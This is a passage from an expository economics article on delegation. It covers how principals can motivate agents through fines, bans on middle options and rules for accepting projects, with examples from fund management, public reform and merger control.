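| Principal's loss from the decision if it succeeds | 0 | 0.021 | 0.016 |

The agent gets 0.156α less for the middle action than for either extreme, and 0.049α less than for the nearest other action the contract allows. The extra 0.049α for that nearest action exactly offsets what an uninformed agent would expect to lose by taking it instead of the middle one, so he has no reason to pretend to be informed.

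The fine does better mainly because it doesn't change the fallback decision. An agent who fails still takes the sensible middle action and pays the fine to the principal, whereas a ban punishes him by forcing a bad decision that hurts them both. A small fine is therefore always worth imposing, but a small ban is worth imposing only under the condition above. With the numbers from Szalay's example (α = 1, *k* = 1/16 and equally likely states), the best fine raises the success rate from 93 to 95 percent and reduces the combined loss by 2.7 percent, more than a hundred times the reduction from the best ban.

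In Szalay's example, a fund manager accepts a fine for tracking a market index. The index is the middle option because a manager with no information of his own does best to hold it. The fine makes his promise of active management credible to investors. A manager with better information wants to take larger positions for or against particular investments, so one who has done his research seldom wants to hold the index and seldom pays the fine. A manager whose pay rises in proportion to the fund's results also naturally shares investors' interest in good decisions. Szalay offers this as an explanation of why active management exists, but does not test whether managers who face such a fine do more research.

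A fine for holding exactly the index would probably not be enough, because a manager could hold the index with a few small changes and claim to be active. The fine also has to cover portfolios close to the index. An investor can measure how close a portfolio is by calculating what fraction of it differs from the index.

*Portfolio Performance and Agency* (Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter, 2004) combines limits on what a fund manager may hold with pay for results. If the manager can credibly communicate what he has learned, his contract restricts his choice of portfolio and pays him a fraction of a benchmark, such as an index, plus a bonus proportional to how far he beats it. If he cannot, Dybvig and colleagues consider an added incentive to report extreme signals, which resembles the higher pay for extreme actions in Szalay's contract.

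Pay linked to a benchmark, unlike a fine for holding it, leaves the middle option as safe as before. A manager whose bonus depends on beating the index can still avoid any gain or loss by holding the index. According to Stanford's business school, Admati and Pfleiderer found that the distortions from benchmarks can waste 20 to 50 percent of the value of an active manager's information, and that benchmarks gave managers no more reason to work hard than other forms of pay.

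An organization can also discourage the status quo without a formal fine. Szalay suggests that some firms do this by committing to a culture of activism, in which division managers are expected to favor new projects. In a variant of his model, a manager chooses between a safe status quo and an uncertain innovation, and a bias towards innovation can raise the expected payoff because it makes him screen projects more carefully. However, he sometimes has to gamble on a project he knows little about.

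### Where a gap goes wrong

A gap that is too wide can be worse than none. In the table of stakes, an agent with α = 0.8 always succeeds in gathering information if the gap has a half-width of 0.30. If the principal chooses 0.5 to be safe, the agent cannot become more diligent, but the harm to his informed decisions is more than four times as large. The combined loss is then 0.121, compared with 0.092 at the best width and 0.113 with no gap.

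When the agent is unmotivated, removing the middle does harm through his failures. If α is 0.2, a gap of half-width 0.5 raises the success rate from 20 to about 33 percent. But he still fails two times in three, and each failure now causes a much larger loss, so the combined loss rises from 0.163 to 0.253. The ban does make him work harder, so a principal who looks only at his effort could wrongly conclude that it helped. It is better for her to raise his stake, if she can, or to leave him the middle option.

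The principal also has to put the gap in the right place. Suppose she believes the agent's default is 0.2, when it is really 0, and forbids everything between −0.3 and 0.7. An uninformed agent moves only to −0.3, while an informed one loses as much as he would with a gap of the same width centered on 0. The value of information rises to 0.191α instead of 0.271α, so an error of a tenth of the range removes more than three quarters of the added incentive. If she is wrong by 0.5, the gap starts at the agent's default, so he keeps using it, and the ban makes information less valuable to him.

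Removing the middle options can also be the wrong restriction if effort changes the situation instead of revealing it. Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon (2024), in *Delegation with Endogenous States*, study an agent who always learns the state but can influence it by working harder. In one example, a manager opens a new branch, looks for customers and then decides how many people to employ. Harder work makes a large customer base more likely, so the chief executive should set a minimum number of employees. A manager who has not looked for customers then ends up with a large branch and few sales. Suppose the right staff size is equally likely to lie anywhere from *e* to 1 + *e*, where *e* is the manager's effort, and that effort costs him *e*²/4. To get an effort of 0.5, the chief executive has to forbid any size below 1, even though the right size is below 1 half of the time.

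In this model a gap is best only when effort makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. Gerardi and colleagues give the example of an official who can adapt an existing project, with predictable results, or try to develop a new one, which may turn out much better or much worse. A mayor who wants him to try the new project should let him spend a large amount or nothing, since a moderate budget suits the existing project, which takes little work. If effort instead brings the outcome closer to an ideal, as when a manager assembles a balanced team, the best rule forbids both extremes.

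## Adjusting the ban for a biased or career-minded agent

In Szalay's model, the agent and the principal want the same decision, and their only conflict is that the agent is reluctant to work for the information. Many agents also have a stake in the decision itself. A manager may prefer running a large business to running a small one, and an official may care most about keeping his post. Both motives change which options the principal should remove.

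### A manager who likes to build large

Ball and Gao's *Benefiting from Bias* (2024) adds a bias to Szalay's model. Suppose again that the right size of an investment is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The board wants the right size, but the manager always wants β more. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen size and the size they want. Like Szalay's agent, the manager learns either everything or nothing about the right size. The board doesn't have to compensate him for his effort, so it counts only its own loss from the decision.

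If the manager already knew the right size, the board would do best with a ceiling at 1 − β, which is 0.8 for a manager who wants 0.2 too much. Ball and Gao prove that when he has to investigate, the best permitted set always excludes 0.5 + β, the size he would choose without information. The set takes one of three forms.

| Form | What the manager may build | When it is best in this example |
|---|---|---|
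| Gap and ceiling | Sizes some way below 0.5 + β, and sizes some way above it up to a ceiling | Always, if β is at most 1/4 |
| Plain ceiling | Everything up to a ceiling between 0.5 and 0.5 + β | If β is above 1/4 and stronger incentives soon stop producing much more effort |
| Ceiling and one very high size | Everything up to a ceiling below 0.5 + β, and one size that both parties think is too large in every state | Only for unusual effort costs and a large bias |

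The dividing line is at β = 1/4 because there the manager's default, 0.5 + β, equals 1 − β, the ceiling that suits an informed manager. If β is below 1/4, the default is under that ceiling. The board then wants an informed manager to be able to build somewhat larger than his default, so it bans the default and allows some sizes above it. If β is above 1/4, sizes above the default leave the board worse off even when the manager is informed, and its only reason to allow them is that they make him work harder.

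The reason for a gap is strongest when the cost of learning is moderate. Ball and Gao use the logarithmic cost function from Szalay's example and find that for some biases a gap is best only at intermediate costs. When the cost is low, the manager investigates even without the high sizes, and when it is high, he hardly investigates even with them. A plain ceiling below his default also provides some of the same incentive as a gap, since it keeps an uninformed manager from getting what he wants.

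Allowing one very high size in addition to those below a ceiling can slightly increase a manager's incentive to gather information. Suppose a manager has a bias of 0.3 and a ceiling of 0.5, but the board also lets him build 2.07, although the right size is never above 1 and he never wants more than 1.3. He would choose 2.07 only on learning that the right size is above 0.985, because 0.5 is then even further from what he wants. The extra option raises his value of information by 13 percent, from about 0.0027 to 0.0030. Ball and Gao construct a cost function for which this small increase is decisive, because effort jumps once the value of information passes a threshold. With Szalay's cost function, their numerical results suggest that combining a ceiling with a very high size is never best over the range they examine.

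### How a small bias can help the board

In the usual theory, where the agent already knows the facts, a smaller bias is always better for the principal. Ball and Gao show that a larger bias can be better when the agent has to investigate. With an unbiased manager, banning the options around the default hurts both parties equally if the investigation fails, because they agree on what to do without information. A biased manager would choose differently from the board in that case, so the board can ban his preferred option and still allow its own.

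Suppose the board forbids every size within *w* of the manager's default. A manager who has learned nothing finds the two edges of the gap equally bad, and by assumption he takes the lower one, which the board prefers. His expected loss is 1/12 + *w*², and the board's is 1/12 + (*w* − β)². If *w* equals β, he builds exactly 0.5, the size the board would choose without information. The ban then does the board no harm when the investigation fails, but it still raises the manager's loss. It also does little harm when he succeeds, since the gap adds only 2*w*³/3 to either party's expected loss.

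A small gap is therefore always worth having with a slightly biased manager, but with an unbiased one only if he already succeeds often enough. The threshold in this example is 63 percent, lower than the 86 percent given earlier, because the board now ignores the burden of his effort.

The table shows what the best gap achieves with Szalay's cost function and *k* = 0.05. In each case the board also sets the best ceiling. Losses are in thousandths.

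| Manager's bias | Board's loss without a gap | Best half-width of the gap | Size he builds if he learns nothing | Success rate with the gap | Board's loss with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7 | 0.119 | 0.38 | 85% | 15.1 |
| 0.018 | 16.1 | 0.127 | 0.39 | 86% | 14.8 |
| 0.1 | 25.2 | 0.146 | 0.45 | 87% | 20.7 |

Without a gap, the board does best with the unbiased manager. With a gap, it does best with a manager whose bias is about 0.018, because he works slightly harder and his uninformed choice is closer to the middle. A manager with a bias of 0.1 works even harder, but he distorts too many of his informed decisions.

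Ball and Gao prove the result with a simple shift. Take the best permitted set for an unbiased manager and move every option in it up by β. To a manager with bias β, the new set looks exactly as the old one looked to the unbiased manager, so he makes the same effort *e*. When he fails, he builds β more than the unbiased manager would have built, which brings him closer to 0.5. When he succeeds, he builds β too much on average. The board's gain is

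β[2w(1 − e) − β].

The first term is the benefit of a better uninformed choice, and the second is the loss from the bias. In the first row of the table, *w* is 0.119 and *e* is about 0.85, so the gain is positive for any bias below about 0.035 and largest near 0.017.

The formula also implies that bias helps the board only within limits. If the manager almost always succeeds, 1 − *e* is close to zero, so the board bears the loss from his bias but rarely uses the punishment that harms it less. If his bias is large, the β² term outweighs the benefit. In the uniform example with this cost function, the best bias for the board is never more than about 0.045, although delegating to an informed manager is worthwhile for any bias up to 0.5. Ball and Gao find that the gain peaks when *k* is between 0.07 and 0.08. At 0.08, the best bias is 0.036, and it lowers the board's loss by only about 2 percent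 compared with an unbiased manager.

Ball and Gao's theorem covers quadratic losses and states distributed symmetrically around their average. It also requires that the unbiased manager respond strongly enough to incentives, which in the uniform example means that *k* is at most 1/12. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. When *k* is 0.1, the board wouldn't set a gap for an unbiased manager, yet a bias of 0.04 and a gap of half-width 0.10 still lower its loss from 36.2 to 35.8 thousandths. Ball and Gao don't solve the problem for flexible learning, but they expect that a bias could still help if the agent never learned the truth perfectly, as long as he sometimes learned very little.

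The board also needs to know which way the manager leans. Suppose it chooses the permitted set in the second row of the table, but the manager wants 0.018 too little. The gap is then off to one side of his default, his success rate falls from 86 to about 84 percent, and the board loses 17.1 thousandths, compared with 16.1 if it had not restricted him. In Ball and Gao's application, a politician picks an adviser whose politics differ slightly from hers. She can gain from the difference only if she knows its direction and roughly its size. Otherwise, an adviser who agrees with her is the safer choice.

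### When the gap corrects the choice and not the effort

A gap can also be useful when the agent's effort doesn't affect what he learns. In *Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent*, Semenov (2012) studies an agent who knows the facts with a fixed probability. He may be an inexperienced junior manager, or rely on a pilot project that sometimes reveals nothing. Unlike the manager above, he wants lower decisions than the principal does. If he knows nothing, he would choose the average state, which is too low for her. A gap around the average pushes him to a higher decision.

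The permitted sets look much like those of Ball and Gao. Semenov finds that the principal should allow two ranges with a gap between them if the bias is small, one upper range and a single low option if it is medium, and only the upper range if it is large. The single low option lies at or below the lowest decision she would allow an agent who always knows the facts. So at medium biases she forbids more in the middle but lets the agent go further down, because he may have learned that a low decision is right. Semenov compares such sets to the choice of a Canadian judge, who either acquits or picks from a range of sentences set by law.

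In Semenov's model, the gap never pushes the uninformed agent as far as the principal's favorite decision, because pushing him past it would only hurt her. In Ball and Gao's model, the gap is often wide enough to push him well past it, because he then works harder to become informed. For the manager with a bias of 0.018, the best half-width would be about 0.016 if his success rate were fixed at 86 percent, and he would build almost exactly 0.5 when uninformed. Because his success rate depends on his effort, the best half-width is 0.127, and he builds 0.39 when uninformed.

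When the agent's chance of being informed is fixed, the principal also no longer benefits from his bias. Semenov (2018), in *Delegation to a possibly ignorant agent*, finds that the principal always gains as a constant bias shrinks. He also concludes that if the agent's effort determines his chance of being informed, the principal should give a strongly biased agent more choice to encourage him. Ball and Gao object that this extension overlooks how the permitted set changes the agent's effort. A principal should therefore find out why her agent is sometimes ignorant. If he can't help it, she should make the gap just wide enough to improve his guess, since a wider one makes his decisions worse without making him better informed.

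### An official who wants to keep his post

The manager's bias concerns the decision itself, but an agent may also worry about what the decision reveals about him. In *Constraining to Motivate*, the agent is an official who can keep the status quo or choose a moderate or a radical reform. The principal, a minister, sees his choice and decides whether to keep him before learning how the reform turned out.

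The numbers below use one of the paper's own settings. The status quo is at 0, moderate reform at 1 and radical reform at 3, and these are the right choices with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. An aligned official, like the minister, loses the square of the distance between his choice and the right one. A misaligned official always wants the status quo and loses the square of his choice's distance from it. Both kinds also gain from keeping their post, and only the official knows which kind he is. The minister can commit to a set of permitted options but not to a rule about whom she keeps. She keeps an official only if, given his choice, he seems at least as likely to be aligned as a replacement drawn from the same pool.

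If all three options are open, choosing the status quo makes an official look misaligned, and the minister replaces him. An aligned official therefore prefers moderate reform even when he knows the status quo is right. An investigation helps him only when it shows that radical reform is best, so it is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to him. If he didn't care about his post, it would be worth 1.0, because he would also choose the status quo when the investigation showed that it was best. When an investigation costs more than 0.8, both kinds of official choose moderate reform without investigating and keep their posts.

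The minister cannot fix this by threatening to replace anyone who chooses moderate reform. A misaligned official who expected to lose his post anyway would choose the status quo. Only aligned officials would then choose moderate reform, and she would want to keep them.

She can remove one of the options instead. The table compares the four sets of permitted options for two values of the post. The last column gives her average loss when half of all officials are aligned, the post is worth 2 and an investigation costs 0.9, assuming that the aligned official investigates whenever the model allows it. This average excludes her gains from replacing misaligned officials.

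| Permitted options | Highest cost at which an aligned official investigates, post worth 2 | The same, post worth 3.5 | Minister's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.8 at most | 0.8 at most | 1.0 |
| No status quo | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| No moderate reform | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| No radical reform | Never | Never | 1.0 |

Nobody was choosing the status quo, but removing it still gets aligned officials to investigate. Moderate reform is now the least ambitious option, so every misaligned official takes it. An aligned official who investigates takes it four times in five and chooses radical reform otherwise. If half of all officials are aligned, one who picks moderate reform has only a 44 percent chance of being aligned, so the minister replaces him. Only aligned officials choose radical reform, so she keeps those who do. An aligned official who has not investigated must now either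 choose moderate reform and lose his post or risk a radical reform that is probably wrong. If he investigates, he can choose radical reform when it is right and lose his post only when moderate reform is better.

This is consistent with the earlier rule that banning an option other than the default can't motivate the agent, because that rule concerns an agent who cares only about the results of the decision. For him, removing the status quo would make information less valuable. The official also cares about how his choice looks, and the ban changes what the minister infers about him if he chooses moderate reform.

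Removing radical reform is the mistake mentioned earlier, since it bans the option most useful to an informed agent and leaves the safe one open. A minister who worries about reckless officials might well make this mistake. In the table, her average loss stays the same only because no one would have investigated at a cost of 0.9 anyway.

Szalay's remedy is to ban moderate reform, the safe option. When the post is worth 2, this gets officials to investigate at higher costs than any other ban does. But the decisions are worse than if nobody had investigated, because misaligned officials keep the status quo, and aligned ones also keep it when moderate reform would have been right. If the post is worth 3.5, aligned officials instead choose radical reform in those cases to save their careers, and the minister's average loss rises to 2.4.

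With a career-minded agent, removing the moderate option can weaken the reason to investigate. Suppose that radical reform is at 5 instead of 3 and the post is worth 15.5. With all three options, information is worth 3.2 to an aligned official. Without moderate reform it is worth 1.9, because he takes the radical option by default and learns something useful only when the status quo is right. The condition given earlier requires that the official's safe choice no longer be safe. The minister can meet it by removing that choice or by credibly threatening to punish it. The comparison of losses shows that punishing it can be better, because an informed official can still use it.

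### When the career remedy applies

The ban on the status quo makes investigation possible but doesn't guarantee it. At costs between 0.8 and 1.2, the model has a second stable outcome in which both kinds of official still choose moderate reform and the minister keeps them both. Which outcome occurs depends on what officials expect her to do, so a minister who wants them to investigate probably has to make it widely understood that choosing moderate reform no longer protects anyone's job. If she fails, she is no worse off than before the ban, because officials weren't choosing the status quo anyway. This depends on there being only three options. With more, an official might choose a slightly bolder reform than the facts call for in order to look aligned, and the ban can then hurt the minister.

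Making the post more valuable also helps only up to a point. In this example, a post worth less than 1 doesn't affect what the official does. As the post's value approaches 4, an uninformed official becomes more tempted to choose radical reform just to keep it. With the status quo banned, the highest cost at which he will investigate peaks at 1.44, when the post is worth 3.2, and falls back to 0.8 when it is worth 4.

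Which extreme option to remove depends on the direction of the suspected misalignment. If the minister suspects that some officials want radical reform whatever the facts, she should consider removing the radical option. Whichever extreme she removes, a misaligned official would prefer moderate reform among the options left.

Instead of a formal ban, the minister can use a public commitment to change, a financial penalty or a legal obstacle, as long as it stops officials from choosing the option. *Constraining to Motivate* gives the example of China's experimental zones, where local officials had authority to carry out reforms but could not keep the status quo, and where success often advanced their careers. The paper acknowledges that geography, investment and central support also mattered, and it does not test how much ruling out the status quo contributed.

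An alternative is to give the decision to someone whose job does not depend on it, such as a technocrat or an official in his last term. If he is aligned, he investigates whenever the cost of investigating is below 1.0 and acts on what he finds, even if that means keeping the status quo. If he is misaligned, he always keeps the status quo. When half of all officials are aligned, the minister's average loss is 1.2, twice the loss under the ban on the status quo. When nine in ten are aligned, it is 0.24, compared with 0.28 under the ban. The ban still lets her identify and keep some aligned officials, which may be worth more than this small difference. Its main drawback is that it forces a reform when none is needed, so it suits a minister who doubts her officials and thinks the status quo is rarely right.

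## Setting acceptance rules when the agent searches for proposals

In the models so far, both parties know which actions are possible, and the agent's task is to find out which one is right. But many principals don't know which actions are possible. A competition authority can estimate who would gain and lose from a merger that a firm proposes, but it doesn't know which other mergers the firm could have proposed. A dean reviewing a department's hiring proposal is in the same position.

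Eric Rasmusen's note *A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance* has an example with two projects. Project A gives the agent 9 and the principal 10, and is always available. Project B gives the agent 7 and the principal 100, and is available 70 percent of the time. Only the agent knows whether B is available. He can hide a project but can't invent one, and both parties get nothing if the principal rejects his proposal.

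If the principal accepts any proposal, the agent always proposes A and she gets 10. If she commits to rejecting A, he proposes B whenever he has it, and her expected payoff rises to 0.7 × 100 = 70. Rejecting A benefits her as long as B is available more than 10% of the time.

This ban changes which project the agent proposes. Unlike the bans in Szalay's model, it doesn't make him learn anything, since he already knows which projects he has. The drawback is that the principal gets nothing in the 30 percent of cases where A is his only project. She must keep to the rule even then, although accepting A after all would be worth 10 to her.

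### Choosing a standard for mergers

Armstrong and Vickers (2010) study this problem in general in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*. Their 2008 draft with the same title explains that the work began with a question about merger control. An authority using a total welfare standard permits any merger whose combined effect on profits and consumers is positive, while one using a consumer welfare standard blocks any merger that harms consumers. Many economists think the authority should aim for total welfare, but most jurisdictions focus more on consumers.

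An authority that cares about total welfare may do better with the consumer standard. Suppose a firm could buy a large rival, which would add 8 to profits and cost consumers 2, for a total gain of 6. It could also buy a smaller company, which would add 5 to profits and give consumers 3, for a total gain of 8. Both mergers pass the total welfare standard, so the firm proposes the more profitable one. The consumer standard rules out the large rival, so the firm buys the smaller company and the total gain rises from 6 to 8.

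If the smaller company is not for sale, however, the consumer standard blocks the only merger on offer and loses the gain of 6. The authority should therefore use this standard only if the better merger is possible more than three times in four. Armstrong and Vickers leave out conditional approvals, but in practice authorities approve many mergers on conditions, such as the sale of some assets.

### How high to set the bar

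Suppose that the agent may have several projects and proposes the permitted one that gives him the highest payoff. A project gives the agent *u* and the principal *v*, which may be negative, and she sees both payoffs for the project he proposes. Armstrong and Vickers show that she should accept a project if *v* is at least some cutoff *r*(*u*). The agent's choice depends on the share of projects she permits at each *u*, regardless of their *v*, so she may as well permit those with the highest *v*.

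To find the cutoff, take a project that lies exactly on it and suppose that it is the agent's best permitted project. If she accepts it, she gets *r*(*u*). If she had ruled it out, he would have proposed his next-best permitted project, or nothing. The cutoff is in the right place when she is indifferent between the two:

r(u) = her expected payoff from the agent's next-best permitted project,

counting zero if he has none. If *r*(*u*) were lower than this, she would gain by ruling the project out. If it were higher, she would be rejecting projects that are better than what she can expect instead.

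The principal should therefore turn down some projects that would benefit her, unless the agent never has more than one. A project that barely benefits him only has to be harmless to her, because he is unlikely to have another that benefits him even less. The more a project benefits him, the more alternatives might take its place, and the more it should have to benefit her before she accepts it.

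The cutoff is easy to calculate if the number of projects follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent chance events. Learning that the agent has one particular project then tells her nothing about how many others he has. Let μ now stand for the average number of projects. When *u* rises slightly, the next-best project may also come from the thin strip of projects just added. If it does, she gets the average *v* of the permitted projects in that strip instead of the *r*(*u*) that she expected from everything below it. Therefore

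r′(u) = μ × f(u) × (share that passes) × (average v of those that pass − r(u)),

where *f*(*u*) is the density of projects at *u*. Suppose that *u* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and *v* anywhere between −1 and 1, independently of *u*. The density is then 1, and a share (1 − *r*)/2 of projects passes. Their average *v* is (1 + *r*)/2, which exceeds *r* by (1 − *r*)/2. The equation becomes r′ = μ(1 − r)²/4, and since *r*(0) = 0, the solution is

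r(u) = μu/(4 + μu).

With two projects on average, the cutoff is 0.2 for a project that gives the agent 0.5 and 1/3 for one that gives him 1. In this case *r*(1) is also the principal's expected payoff from the rule, because the alternatives to a project that gives the agent 1 include every other project the agent might have. The table compares this rule with simpler ones.

| Average number of projects | Accept anything harmless | Best single cutoff for all projects | Best rule | Principal picks from everything the agent has |
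|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.199 | 0.200 | 0.213 |
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.330 | 0.333 | 0.368 |
| 4 | 0.432 | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.568 |
| 10 | 0.497 | 0.694 | 0.714 | 0.801 |

If she accepted everything, she would get 0 on average, so most of the benefit comes from rejecting harmful projects. A higher cutoff adds little when the agent seldom has a choice of projects, but a great deal when he has many. A single cutoff gives her nearly all of the benefit, and in these four cases it is about 0.11, 0.21, 0.35 and 0.56. She can apply it without knowing what the agent gains from his proposal.

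These figures assume that the principal ignores the agent's payoff. If an authority instead cares about total welfare, and so weighs profits equally with consumers' gains, the equation becomes r′ = μ(1 − r)²/4 − 1. With four possible mergers on average, the solution is *r* = 0 for every merger, which is the consumer standard. With fewer, the authority should tolerate some harm to consumers when profits are large, and with more, it should require a benefit to consumers that grows with profits.

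In *Merger Policy with Merger Choice*, Volker Nocke and Michael Whinston model a single target firm with several possible buyers, only one of which can be part of a proposal. They find that the antitrust authority should require a minimum gain for consumers that rises with the size of the merging firms. Large merging firms would therefore face a stricter test than the estimated effect on consumers alone would justify.

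American law seems to leave little room for such a test. Courts require the agencies to establish a "reasonable probability" that a merger would harm competition, according to Werden (2024, *New Merger Guidelines Treat a Proposed Merger Like Schrödinger's Cat*). The agencies have therefore compared the most likely future with the merger to the most likely future without it. An agency would probably struggle to block a harmless merger just because a better one might have been possible, unless it could show that the better one was likely to follow.

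### When the agent has to find the projects

So far we have assumed that the agent has his projects from the start. If he has to search for them, a strict rule also makes searching less rewarding, so the principal may do best to accept some projects that harm her.

Suppose the agent's effort *h* is the probability that he finds a single project, and that effort costs him *h*²/4. If he finds nothing, both parties get zero. Let *B* be the agent's expected payoff once he has found a project and *A* the principal's, counting a rejected project as zero. He works until the marginal cost of effort equals *B*, so his effort increases with *B*, and the principal's expected payoff is *h* × *A*.

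Now suppose that she permits a few more projects, each paying *u* and *v*. For each unit of probability that they add, *A* rises by *v* and *B* by *u*. Her expected payoff changes by

h × v + A × h′(B) × u.

The left-hand term is what she gets from the new projects themselves. The right-hand term is what she gains because he works harder and is more likely to find any project at all. She should permit them if the sum is positive, which means

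v ≥ −γu, where γ = A × h′(B)/h(B).

The best rule is a straight line that slopes downward from zero. The principal accepts a project that harms her if it benefits the agent enough in proportion to the harm. If his effort doesn't respond to the reward, γ is zero, and she accepts exactly the projects that don't harm her.

With payoffs distributed as before, γ is about 0.62. The table compares this rule with three others, the last of which was the best rule when the agent already had two projects on average.

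| The principal accepts | Chance that the agent finds a project | Her expected payoff from a project he finds | Her expected payoff overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Projects with v ≥ −0.62u | 71% | 0.218 | 0.154 |
| Projects with v ≥ 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Projects with v ≥ u/(2 + u) | 38% | 0.239 | 0.090 |

Under the best rule, nearly a quarter of the projects the principal accepts harm her, yet she does 23 percent better than if she rejected them. The strict rule that suited an agent who already had projects now gives her less than three quarters of what she would get by accepting every harmless project. It discourages the agent from searching and rejects good projects even when there is no alternative.

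A ban has the opposite effect on effort here than in the plant example, where the manager had to build something even if he had learned nothing. An agent who finds nothing now proposes nothing, and no ban can push his payoff below zero. Forbidding a project can only reduce what he gets from searching, like the ban on the small plant. A principal who can penalize the agent for doing nothing is closer to Szalay's case. A chief executive might do this by cutting the budget of a division that proposes no projects, but a competition authority cannot, because a firm is always free not to merge.

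People may also respond badly to restrictions for reasons outside the model. Armstrong and Vickers cite an experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld in which restricting people's choices sometimes reduced their motivation.

The 2008 draft reaches the linear rule through a richer model, in which the agent searches over time and decides when to stop. In one version he pays a cost *C* for each new project that he looks at, nobody minds the delay, and the principal cares only about her own payoff. He keeps looking until he finds a project that she permits. She therefore wants the average *v* of the permitted projects to be as high as possible, subject to his finding the search worthwhile. Let *Z* be that average. Permitting one more project raises the average if *v* is above *Z*, and it also encourages him in proportion to *u*, so the cutoff is

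r(u) = Z − γu,

where γ now measures how much she would gain if it were slightly easier to keep him searching. In the uniform example, the solution is

r(u) = 1 − 1.86C × (1 + 1.73u).

If a look costs 0.01, the principal accepts only projects that give her at least 0.95 to 0.98, because the agent will keep looking until he finds one. If a look costs 0.1, her cutoff falls from 0.81 for projects that give him nothing to 0.49 for those that give him the most. At 0.3, it falls from 0.44 to −0.52. She accepts projects that harm her only if a look costs more than about 0.2.

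This rule leaves the agent with no expected gain from searching, so if the principal underestimates the agent's costs, or sets the bar slightly too high for another reason, he won't search and she will get no proposal. Since she loses little by setting the bar slightly too low, she should probably set it below the calculated optimum when she is unsure of his costs.

As the two parties become more impatient, the principal's rule moves toward the simple effort rule above, which has a slope of −0.62. The published article's abstract no longer mentions search over time and instead refers to an agent who "must invest effort to discover a project". *A model of delegated project choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2009), a revision between the two versions, already used this wording. The published abstract also adds a principal who can pay for a desirable project, and schemes more complex than a permitted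 set.

According to the draft's summary, a principal whose agent already has his projects should act as if she cared less about his payoff than she really does, while one whose agent must search may need to act as if she cared more. A merger's high profit therefore counts against approving it if the firm had several partners to choose from, but is a reason for leniency if the firm would not otherwise have looked for a partner. The principal needs to know whether the agent has to search for proposals before she sets the acceptance rule.

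### What a simple cutoff guarantees

The best rules above depend on the probabilities of every kind of project, which few principals know. In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) study how much a principal can lose by using a simple rule. In their main model, the agent examines a fixed number of candidates and proposes one, and the principal commits to accepting any candidate worth at least θ to her. If no project harms her, a suitable θ guarantees her at least half the expected payoff she would get by picking her favorite from the same candidates, however much the agent's aims differ from hers.

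She can set θ so that the chance that at least one candidate reaches it is one half. The argument then has three steps:

1. When at least one candidate reaches θ, she gets at least θ, whichever one the agent proposes. This is worth θ/2 to her on average.
2. When a candidate is worth more than θ, there is at least a one-half chance that no other candidate reaches θ. The agent then has to propose this one, and she gets the whole excess. On average she therefore gets at least half of the sum of all the candidates' excesses over θ.
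3. Her favorite candidate is worth no more than θ plus that sum, so she gets at least half of its expected value.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg found this proof by connecting delegation with a known puzzle about a gambler who sees prizes one at a time and must take or leave each one. The gambler who takes the first prize above θ is like the principal whose agent proposes his own favorite candidate above θ. Prophet inequalities compare this gambler with a prophet who sees all the prizes in advance.

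The guarantee improves to 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, if the two parties' payoffs are independent and vary continuously. She should then set θ so that there is a 63 percent chance that some candidate passes. If she can also see the agent's payoff and sets a higher cutoff for projects he likes more, the guarantee approaches 74.5 percent as the number of candidates grows. These figures are for the worst case. In the uniform example above, the best single cutoff gave her between 86 and 94 percent of what she would get by choosing for herself.

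A small change to Rasmusen's example shows how a cutoff can come close to the lower limit. If B is available only 10 percent of the time, the principal gets 10 on average whether she accepts everything or only B. If she could choose for herself, she would get 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, so either cutoff gives her 53 percent of that.

To choose θ, the principal has to know how many candidates the agent examines, but not what he gains from them. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing how much effort the agent puts in matters more to her than knowing how much he likes his proposal.

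### Accepting weak proposals some of the time

A cutoff either accepts or rejects each project. Rasmusen's note considers a rule under which the principal always accepts B and accepts A half of the time. An agent who has B still proposes it, because he gets 7 from B and expects only half of 9 from proposing A. An agent who has only A proposes A, so the principal expects 70 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 71.5. She could accept A with a probability as high as 7/9 before an agent who has B would prefer to propose A.

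Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, show that a rule of this kind is best for a principal who can't put probabilities on which projects the agent has and wants to minimize her largest possible regret. Her regret is the difference between her payoff from her favorite available project and the payoff she gets. The next table applies this criterion to Rasmusen's two projects, assuming that the agent proposes B when he is indifferent.

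| How often she accepts A | Largest regret | Expected payoff if B is available 70% of the time | Expected payoff if B is available 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 times in 9 | 2.2 | 72.3 | 17 |
| Half of the time | 5 | 71.5 | 14.5 |
| Never | 10 | 70 | 10 |

In Guo and Shmaya's general solution, the principal always approves a project if her payoff from it meets a threshold, which is above zero. She approves any other project with a probability that falls as the agent's payoff rises, so that he does not gain by hiding a better one. In a 1995 survey by James Poterba and Lawrence Summers, American firms reported requiring returns on new investments well above their cost of capital. Guo and Shmaya suggest that the positive threshold may explain this, though firms may have other reasons, such as making up for optimistic forecasts.

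Armstrong and Vickers doubt that a principal could commit to a lottery in practice. They also point out that random rejection can help only if a rejected agent loses his other projects. If he can return with another proposal, he might as well propose A first. A firm whose merger has failed can usually look for another partner, so lotteries are poorly suited to merger control.

Making the unwanted project harder to propose can work better than rejecting it at random. Kleinberg and Kleinberg mention research on managers who discourage some proposals by demanding longer justifications. If the paperwork for A reduces the agent's payoff by slightly more than 2, he proposes B whenever he has it and still proposes A when he doesn't. The principal then gets 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73, as much as if she could see every project he has. Like Szalay's fine on the middle option, the paperwork burdens the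 agent without making the decision worse.

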